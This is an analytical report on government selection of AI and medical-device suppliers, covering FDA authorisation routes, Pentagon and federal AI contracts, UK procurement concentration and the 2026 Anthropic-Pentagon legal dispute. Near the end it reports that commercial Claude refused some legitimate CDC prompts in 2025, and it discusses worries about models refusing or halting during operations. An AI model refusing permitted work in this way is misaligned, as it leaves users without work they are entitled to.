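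They then modelled the market to estimate how much testing would be best. The US requirement was statistically indistinguishable from the level that maximised the total benefit to buyers and sellers. Europe could have gained 3% to 7% by requiring trials at least 16 months longer. It was already benefiting from the stricter US rules, and would have been 6.4% worse off if those rules had been as light as its own.

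The strict regime left fewer suppliers, but buyers were still better off because they could trust the products. The study covers one product in one decade, and both regions tested for safety, so it can't show what would happen without safety tests. It also simplifies how firms decide whether to enter. The estimated gains are even larger, at 15% to 18%, in an ideal case where regulators learn as much from products already on sale as from trials, at no extra cost. Rules of that kind would let new firms enter earlier without leaving buyers uninformed.

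### AI devices have many makers and fewer owners

The FDA also authorises medical devices that contain AI, most of which analyse images such as X-rays and CT scans. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, including 331 in 2025 alone. Of these, 1,376 (96.2%) went through 510(k), 37 through De Novo and 17 through premarket approval. Nearly all the makers could therefore point to an earlier device instead of acting as pioneers.

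This market looks open. Golshani and Joseph found 740 makers, 502 of them with a single authorisation. The 13 makers with ten or more held 17.3% of all authorisations, and the most prolific had 51. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, put start-ups' share at 64.9% and large established firms' share at 26.9%, though they classified most of the smaller makers by founding year and naming conventions.

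Lee and Youn counted 576 makers and Golshani and Joseph counted 740, although both teams used the same list of 1,430 authorisations. Golshani and Joseph treated every company name as a separate maker, without accounting for subsidiaries or takeovers. The FDA's list gives the applicant's name, and a large group may apply under several names.

Grouping companies under their owners changes the counts. In May 2024 the medical equipment company GE HealthCare had 72 of the 882 devices then on the list, according to Radiology Business' *GE HealthCare leads with 72 AI-enabled devices*. About 60 were its own. The other 12 came from three companies it had recently bought, which raised its count by about a fifth: BK Medical had two, and Caption Health and MIM Software had five each. By July 2025 GE HealthCare (2025) claimed 100 authorisations, almost twice as many as Golshani and Joseph counted for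 the largest single name at the end of that year.

In 2024, Siemens Healthineers ranked second to GE with 64 devices, followed by Canon with 28 and Philips with 27, DOTmed reported. Together the four groups held 191 devices, or 21.7% of the list. In Golshani and Joseph's later count, the ten most frequent company names accounted for only 15.2%.

Even when devices are counted by owner, the list isn't concentrated. No other group had more devices than Philips, so the HHI for authorisations in May 2024 must have been below 400, far below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. But authorisation counts don't measure sales, since one device may be in thousands of hospitals and another in none. The list also counts a new version of an old device as a new authorisation, which raises the totals of firms that update their products often.

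Established companies are strongest where they already sell the equipment. By Lee and Youn's figures, large incumbents hold about a third of radiology authorisations but only 8% of the rest. Having sold the hospital its scanner seems to matter at least as much as familiarity with the regulator.

A larger company can buy a start-up that has gotten through 510(k) and acquire its approval along with the product and staff. To see how many firms stay independent, makers therefore have to be counted by current owner, since a count at the time of approval only shows how easily firms enter the market. Most of the spinal implant makers in Rogers's sample stayed independent, but the sample had 20 firms and came from a different market.

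### IDx-DR and the rivals that followed it

IDx-DR is an AI device that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was designed for primary care clinics, which usually have no eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI device of its kind to reach the US market, according to *Advances in Structural and Functional Retinal Imaging and Biomarkers*. Its maker ran a trial at several sites and used the De Novo route because there was no suitable predicate.

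The De Novo decision created a device category based on one company's product. It placed this type of software in Class II and set the *special controls*, the requirements that every later device of the type must meet. Rivals then knew what class their products would be in and what sort of evidence the FDA would want.

*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that EyeArt, a competitor made by Eyenuk, got FDA clearance in 2020. EyeArt used the 510(k) pathway, with IDx-DR as its predicate. A third system, AEYE-DS, came later, when its maker could cite two earlier devices. *Novel Approaches for Early Detection of Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence* lists all three as FDA-cleared screening devices.

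The followers still had to show that their software worked. Eyenuk had plenty of evidence, including a study of more than 100,000 screening visits in which EyeArt detected 91.3% of the cases that needed referral. But it did not have to persuade the FDA that software of this kind could be Class II.

IDx-DR had the US market for AI screening of this kind to itself for about two years. That head start may have been valuable, since clinics that adopted IDx-DR would have had some reason to keep using it. But the approval didn't keep EyeArt out, and it gave EyeArt's maker, Eyenuk, a cheaper route to market than IDx-DR's maker had.

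### Which rules make it pay to be first

Being first gives a firm an advantage when what the agency learns applies only to that firm. The FDA's knowledge of a drug company's past applications helps only that company, while its guidance on how to test a device helps every later applicant. Companies can also keep what they learn to themselves, as Rogers's figures on inexperienced firms suggest, because rivals have to build up their own staff with experience of the process from nothing.

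Who owns the evidence can matter even more. The FDA took nearly a decade to move contact lenses out of Class III, and Rogers attributes this largely to the agency's reliance on manufacturers' proprietary data. The firms that had already paid for approval had no reason to speed up the change. If an agency can use one applicant's results to set rules for the next, the early firm loses this protection. It may then be less willing to produce the evidence unless it gets something in return, such as a short head start.

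The predicate system helps followers only if their products resemble the pioneer's. A rival with a different and possibly safer design may not count as equivalent, and would then need De Novo classification or premarket approval. The pioneer's design can therefore become the standard even as the number of suppliers grows. This could be a problem for AI models too, because a developer might find it cheaper to copy an approved approach than to defend a better one.

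Once patients have one treatment, the FDA is under less pressure to approve another. Something similar could happen in a ministry that already has an AI supplier, because its officials would take a risk by approving a second and get little credit for it. Published deadlines for deciding on each application would limit this effect, though a hurried agency may check less carefully.

The biggest difference between these products and frontier AI models is how long they stay on sale. A seven-month delay costs the maker of a heart device a few percent of the device's lifetime revenue. Frontier developers replace their leading models within months, so the same delay could use up most of a model's commercial life. If a government created an approval agency for AI, early applicants would probably be in the same position as Stern's device pioneers, because there is not yet an agreed way to test frontier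 models. A large developer could keep selling its older models during the wait, but a new firm might have nothing else to sell.

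## Which AI developers have governments chosen, and what followed?

The US and British governments have mostly chosen AI developers by deciding whether to buy, host or test their models, rather than whether the models may go on sale. In the United States, the same few large companies keep being chosen, with one surprising exception. What these companies gained is much harder to establish, because nearly all of them were already growing very fast.

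### From four Pentagon suppliers to eight

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), said its July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were meant to increase the military's use of frontier AI and improve the companies' understanding of "critical national security needs". The second purpose amounts to training the suppliers, who can use what they learn when they bid again.

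*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. It reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements provided for a two-way exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon. The prototypes later became the basis of AI tools on the military's classified networks, so the winners of a fairly small award had a head start on a more important one. OpenAI's models gained access to those networks without a new competition, through an update to its 2025 contract that the company signed on 27 February 2026.

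On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a larger group of AI suppliers for its classified networks. It named seven firms in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), so some news stories count seven and others eight. The official list, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), is SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

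Of the companies on the list, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which merged with xAI earlier in 2026) develop frontier models. Nvidia mainly sells chips, though it also publishes language models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are there largely as cloud companies, and they already shared the Pentagon's main cloud contract with Google. Anthropic was missing because of its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

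| Company | July 2025 award | GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal | Classified networks, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | August 2026 | Yes |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | Yes | August 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Planned, then dropped | No |
| Reflection AI | No | No | Yes |

Reflection AI is the exception. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it raised $2bn the following year, but it had not announced a commercial product when the Pentagon chose it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Two months later it still had not released a model. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked what criteria Reflection had met and whether officials had discussed the award with the president's son Donald Trump Jr., but she offered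 no evidence that they had.

Buyers cannot infer product quality from this award, because there was no product to judge. It may still help Reflection raise money or hire staff, as government investment seems to have done for some Chinese AI firms. It also shows that the Pentagon was willing to admit a newcomer, although Reflection, with $2bn, is not a small business.

The Pentagon has not published the terms of the May agreements. It did not immediately answer a question about money, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, so neither the price nor a ceiling to compare with spending is public.

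*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on papers released to The Intercept about one of the older contracts. The papers describe special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then said it was not. The equivalent passage in the February update is blacked out. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would refuse less often, and a developer deciding how to answer knew that the Pentagon had several other suppliers.

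### Nine months with only Gemini

GenAI.mil is a website where the Pentagon's military and civilian staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) recalls in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, but Claude was never added.

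OpenAI announced its place on the portal on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and work on a military version began that month. In June an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), but it did not launch until the end of August. An announced partnership is therefore a poor guide to when a developer reaches any users. The military version had to clear Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security level for sensitive but unclassified data. Levels 6 and 7, which the May agreements cover, are for classified systems.

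Google had the portal to itself while most of the users arrived.

| Date | Users of GenAI.mil | Models available |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Gemini |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Gemini |
| May 2026 | Over 1.3 million | Gemini |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Gemini |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Gemini |
| 31 August 2026 | No new figure | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok |

The first and fourth figures come from *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), and the July figure comes from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The other two figures are official. The 1.5 million can't be "daily users", as Constantin calls them. By May, the Department of War counted 1.3 million people who had used the platform and "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. Even 99 million prompts would be only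 76 per person, or about one every two days. Many of these people must have tried Gemini a few times and then stopped using it.

This weakens the case that Google gained a lasting advantage. Someone who has typed a dozen questions into Gemini has little to unlearn, and all three models are now on the same site. One defence official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text, and wanted staff to be able to choose. Each model's share of prompts in the months after August would be the best test. The Pentagon's figures count users of the whole platform, so they can't show whether people who started with Gemini stayed with it.

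The US House of Representatives also started with one supplier. In June 2023 its Chief Administrative Officer authorised ChatGPT Plus and no other large language model. Stan (2026), in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT accounted for 88% of the visible AI spending in House records reported in August 2026. That share alone puts the HHI of this spending at 7,744 or more. Concentration in actual AI use may be lower, since AI features included in other software won't appear as AI purchases. The 2023 authorisation may have given ChatGPT a lasting lead, but ChatGPT was also the best-known chatbot, so many offices might have picked it anyway.

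### A dollar for each agency

In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 per agency, and Anthropic offered Claude at the same price. Google's price was 47 cents. In September xAI offered 18 months of Grok for 42 cents. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranged these deals under its OneGov programme.

Evidence on what agencies pay afterwards is thin. GSA extended some of the deals in 2026, and xAI's original offer runs into 2027. The consultancy McKinsey expects agencies to move from $1 contracts to commercial prices through 2027, according to Blake (2026), in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End*. This is a forecast, reported second-hand. It also warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as simple chatbot questions. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which developers usually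 measure and charge for use.) If an agency moved a tenth of its tasks to agents that use 15 times as many tokens, its total use would rise 2.4 times:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4

So bills could more than double even if the price per token stayed the same.

The switching cost model described earlier may explain the offers. In that model, a supplier that expects to overcharge by s next year bids s below cost this year, so a price near zero means that s is about as large as the full cost of supplying the service. If that cost is $120 per employee per year, retraining each employee for a couple of hours on a rival's product could easily cost as much. The offers might therefore make sense as an investment in lock-in.

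But the federal market may be too small for this to be the main motive. At a hypothetical commercial price of $20 per employee per month, selling to all of the roughly two million civilian federal employees would bring in $480m a year. That is less than half a percent of the combined $105bn annual revenue rate that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August 2026. The developers may have cared more about being able to tell other customers that the government used their products, or about the goodwill of officials who might one day regulate them.

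Several developers made the same offer within weeks, and an agency could accept more than one. Staff who have learned to use three products can easily drop any of them. A smaller company that sells chatbots or document search to agencies is at a disadvantage because it can't afford to give its product away for a year.

### Getting authorised, or borrowing an authorisation

A $1 contract is of little use to an agency that may not put its data into the product. FedRAMP, the federal authorisation programme for cloud services, exists so that a supplier can go through one security assessment and reuse it with every agency. The traditional process has five steps:

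1. The supplier works out how much damage a breach would do (low, moderate or high) and documents how it meets the corresponding security controls. There are 323 for the moderate level and 410 for the high one.
2. An accredited independent assessor tests the service.
3. An official at a sponsoring agency reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
4. FedRAMP staff review the file and list the service, so that other agencies can rely on the same evidence.
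5. The supplier keeps sending in security scans and goes through a new assessment each year.

Authorisation has usually taken a year or more, and suppliers' costs range from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. That is negligible for a frontier developer, but a startup with $5m in annual sales would spend 40% of a year's revenue on a $2m authorisation. Finding an agency to sponsor the product can be a bigger obstacle than the cost for a new supplier, because agencies prefer to sponsor products they already want to buy.

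In 2025 FedRAMP began a faster route, called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and lets suppliers apply without a sponsor. That August it gave priority to AI services that federal workers would use routinely, such as chatbots. Dropping the sponsor requirement helps all newcomers, but the priority for general chatbots mostly helps the companies that make the well-known ones. A firm with a specialised AI tool, such as one for inspecting bridges, stays in the ordinary queue.

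A developer without its own authorisation can sell to government through a cloud company that has one. Agencies could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud before OpenAI had any authorisation, and they could use Anthropic's through Amazon's. The developer saves time and money, but the cloud company takes a share of the revenue, controls the customer relationship and can offer rival models alongside the developer's. This may be the only practical way for a small developer to sell to government, and it works only if one of a few cloud companies agrees to carry its model.

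FedRAMP therefore adds little to concentration among the leading developers, who can all afford it or get around it. It probably matters more for the firms below them, and it strengthens the cloud companies. All four companies that hold the Pentagon's main cloud contract were among the eight firms of May 2026.

### Endorsements without a purchase

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under similar voluntary arrangements, and late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested one model from each company.

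Neither institute issues certificates. A private buyer who hears of such an agreement learns that the developer let officials examine its models, but not whether the officials were satisfied. An agreement is a much weaker sign than passing a test with a known failure rate. The buyer learns even less from the absence of an agreement, since the institutes have limited staff and start with the most capable models.

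The developers who went first may have gained a less visible advantage, because their engineers worked with officials while the testing methods were new. A developer whose models shaped a test is likely to find it easier to pass if it later becomes compulsory. Rivals would share the benefit if the institutes published their methods in enough detail, as happened when the FDA published guidance for new types of medical device.

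American officials can also endorse a developer to foreign buyers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete AI packages. Consortia propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the department picks which to promote. The chosen consortia can then seek federal financing support, such as loans and guarantees. Officials will consider a developer's model only if the developer has joined a consortium, which favours companies that already have partners in chips and cloud computing.

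Foreign governments can still buy something else, and a subsidised loan may matter more to them than the endorsement. They also have reason to be wary, because the department that promotes these packages ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off every foreign national from two of its models.

### Britain's biggest AI supplier sold a weather computer

Microsoft has won over £1bn of British public contracts for AI since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir in second place and far more than the rest of the market combined, according to Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) in *Fault Lines*. They take these figures from a tracker by the data company Tussell as it stood in November 2025. The study itself draws on 17 interviews about responsible use of AI in local government, with a focus on services for children with special educational needs.

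The tracker's newer figures differ, with *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) putting Microsoft at £1.03bn and Palantir at £670m. Almost all of Microsoft's total comes from a 2021 contract to supply the Met Office, the national weather service, with a supercomputer. That contract, which lasts ten years according to Think Digital Partners (2025), has little to do with choosing an AI developer in the present sense.

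The claim about the rest of the market was already wrong in 2025. Piggott notes that the tracker then showed about £3.3bn of contracts, and Microsoft's £1.03bn was less than a third of that. By October 2026 the total was £5.2bn across 2,224 contracts. The ten largest suppliers' shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 730, and the smaller firms can add at most another 70 or so. The HHI is therefore at most about 800, far below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

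OpenAI, through its partner Microsoft, is the only frontier developer with even an indirect presence in the top ten. The list includes KPMG, EY, IBM, two national laboratories and Hochtief, a construction company with £300m. Init, in sixth place, has £259m, exactly the amount Transport for London has spent. Several companies on the list, like Microsoft, appear to owe their places to a single large contract. Tussell searches for AI-related keywords in the titles and descriptions of contracts, so it counts contracts for buildings and computers and probably misses models that agencies use through a general cloud contract.

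The interviewees may still be right about local government. One participant complained that councils could choose from only a few specialist providers, who then charged extra for AI features. This can't be tested with a national total that combines supercomputers and consultancy, because a council buying software to manage special needs cases may have two possible suppliers even if the national market has hundreds.

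Palantir is a better example of an early choice that led to another. In December 2025 the British Ministry of Defence announced a follow-on agreement for "continued licencing and support" of Palantir's software. Its notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), states that the software must work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. This requirement creates both a switching cost and a network effect, since a rival would have to match a system that other countries had chosen.

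British buyers also rely heavily on framework agreements, which are closed lists of pre-approved suppliers. Just over a third of the AI contracts in Tussell's data came through one, compared with about a quarter of public contracts in general. A firm that misses the list usually has to wait for the next one. Even so, domestic firms have been catching up. UK-based suppliers have won just under £2.2bn since 2018, compared with £2.28bn for US-based ones. Only a few months earlier, the gap was close to £1bn.

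### How much of the money was real?

The announced contract values are ceilings, and governments often spend far less. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200m award in June 2025, it committed just under $2m, or about 1%. Later orders may have added a good deal, especially after the contract grew to cover classified networks, but the initial commitment better reflects the scale of the first work.

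The gap has widened across the government. Three rounds of the Brookings study by Denford and colleagues report both the money agencies had committed to AI contracts and what the contracts could be worth.

| Year of data | Committed | Potential value | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261m | $355m | 74% |
| 2024 | $675m | $4.6bn | 15% |
| 2026 | $7.2bn | $91.8bn | 8% |

The share can fall without agencies breaking promises, because new contracts have had less time to use up their ceilings and agencies now favour large contracts under which they order work as needed. But concentration measured by potential value reflects the size of a few ceilings, and it will not describe the actual market if agencies never place the orders.

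Even if the Pentagon spent all $800m of its four 2025 awards over two years, the $400m a year would be less than 0.4% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in August 2026.

Think Digital Partners reported that Tussell's tracker put AI contracts at £3.45bn, only about 2.5% of the value of British public IT contracts from 2018 to 2024, even though the tracker counts supercomputers and buildings. Tussell's later yearly figures for the same period add up to about £2.4bn, which would bring the share below 2%, so the company has evidently changed what it counts.

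### Did the winners gain private customers?

By one measure, the commercial market became more concentrated after the July 2025 awards. Surveys by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put the shares of business use of AI models at 32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google in mid-2025, and at 40%, 27% and 21% by the end of the year. The combined share of these companies, three of the four award winners, rose from 77% to 88%.

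Anthropic and Google had been gaining for more than a year before the Pentagon awards, mostly because companies liked their models for programming and other work, so it would be a mistake to credit the Pentagon. The surveys also questioned different groups of companies, and Menlo has a financial interest in one of the winners. Most importantly, the awards went to developers that were already leading, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the awards from the lead these developers already had.

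If anything, events in 2026 point the other way. Anthropic lost its place with the Pentagon early in the year, yet by the end of October its revenue rate was $81bn, more than two and a half times the combined rate of Anthropic and OpenAI in January. It might have grown even faster with the government's favour, but losing a large customer's endorsement did not stop private companies from buying.

No study isolates the effect of any of these awards on a developer's commercial sales. The Brazilian and Air Force studies could measure an effect because they compared winners with firms that narrowly lost, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows which firms narrowly lost these awards. Warren asked whether other companies had negotiated for the May 2026 agreements and failed, which a researcher would need to know. There are also too few frontier developers to form two comparable groups, and each has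 released several models since 2025 that affected its sales far more than a government contract could.

The effect of selection on the government's own later choices can be tested. Three of the four developers chosen in July 2025 were on the classified list in May 2026, and those three are the only ones on GenAI.mil. This pattern is consistent with protection of early winners, but also with officials repeatedly choosing the best American models, since hardly any other American company makes one.

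### Rivalry at the top, and the firms underneath

The Pentagon has a good argument for having chosen several developers at once. Until 2026 its classified systems depended on Anthropic alone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, called it a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it, because the leading developer changes so often. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other developers' models by 10 September. The move took about half a year. It would probably have taken longer if the other developers had not already been working with the Pentagon, though Michael had an incentive to make it sound easy.

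Suppliers also compete on more than price when a buyer has several to compare. Michael said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. This is one official's account, given while Anthropic was suing the government.

But competition among suppliers can weaken safeguards as well as cut prices. Warren's letter cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. A developer that is one of eight has less power to insist on such limits than one that is hard to replace, so the policy that protects the Pentagon from lock-in also makes it easier for the Pentagon to ignore a refusal.

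Smaller firms have a stronger complaint about money than about access. Fortune (2024) calculated that the Defense Department awarded about $670m in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, or roughly $2m each. The four firms that won awards in July 2025 could receive up to $800m combined, more than all of those companies had shared. But the Pentagon's first commitment to OpenAI was only about $2m, the same as the earlier average, so it's too early to say that the large awards displaced the small ones.

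Some small firms gain when agencies can choose among several models. When the CDAO announced the 2025 awards, it said staff could already use a range of models through an Army system that ran on software from Ask Sage, a much smaller company. Someone has to connect the models to the Army's files and control who sees what, and the large developers do not always do this themselves. But firms like Ask Sage depend on agencies wanting a neutral intermediary between them and the developers, and fewer agencies will want one once GenAI.mil offers three models on one site at no charge to the user.

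The small firms most at risk are probably those whose product a general chatbot can replace, such as tools for summarising documents or drafting letters. They face both the $1 offers and the cost of authorisation. Reflection had raised $2bn before its first product, which suggests that almost no small firm could have built a frontier model, with or without the government's help. Simultaneous awards kept several developers competing for the Pentagon's work, but only those that could already afford to compete. Even OpenAI needed almost seven months after its announcement to reach the military's main portal.

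## What happens when a government excludes an AI developer?

In early 2026 the US government stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts.

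### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under those two limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the July 2025 contract worth up to $200m.

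In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the military's AI portal, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by telling officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

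Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave practical as well as moral reasons for refusing. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that a surveillance system using Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

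| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February, 3.47 pm | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gives the Pentagon and some others six months to do so |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth orders the designation and bars military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic |
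| 27 February | OpenAI signs an update to its own contract that lets its models onto classified networks |
| 2 March | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, writes a four-page memo justifying the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notice, and Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract |
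| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after worrying in 2010 that foreign suppliers could leave hidden weaknesses in military computers. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says Hegseth used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, while Grogan cites a different section of the Act, § 1323. Companies challenge exclusions under the 2018 Act directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is why there were two cases.

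Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as a risk that an "adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The district court read this as covering secret attacks, which it found did not include a company openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract.

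Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced the measures on social media before any official had assessed the risk. The government also gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond.

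Evidence in the lawsuit contradicted part of the government's case. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not, because a model does not change once installed and Anthropic has no access to it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

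On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the 2018 law, by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, and Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms.

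| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
| Measures it reviewed | The designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |
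| Result | Mostly unlawful | Lawful, 2–1 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the two cases covered different government actions. The D.C. Circuit was not ruling on the ban on civilian agencies or the order to contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in statute. But the judges also disagreed about what Anthropic had done to provoke the exclusion and how much deference they owed the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

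The definition of risk is another likely weak point in the September ruling. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

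On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. In the meantime, contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon contracts, but civilian agencies and private companies may buy it.

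### Refusing to buy and punishing a supplier

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to limit military operations. Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer for decisions about war. A term such as "lethal autonomous warfare" is also imprecise, so officers might have to settle its meaning with a company while soldiers are in danger. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

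In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business" but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit majority had a similar worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

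This worry is reasonable for AI models in general, because a model's training can make it refuse a request without anyone at the developer intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. But the two disputed limits were contract clauses that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. They could not have shut anything down, and removing them would not have made Claude refuse less often.

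Anthropic's best argument is that a buyer who dislikes the terms can buy something else. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon can do that without stopping other agencies from using the product or private companies from dealing with the seller. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before he called it a threat, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the formal designation.

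The Pentagon's strongest reply is that it can refuse to sign with Anthropic and still receive Claude inside another company's software. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors. The Pentagon could also ban Claude in its contracts for military systems, much as its chief information officer did in March, without restricting the contractors' other business.

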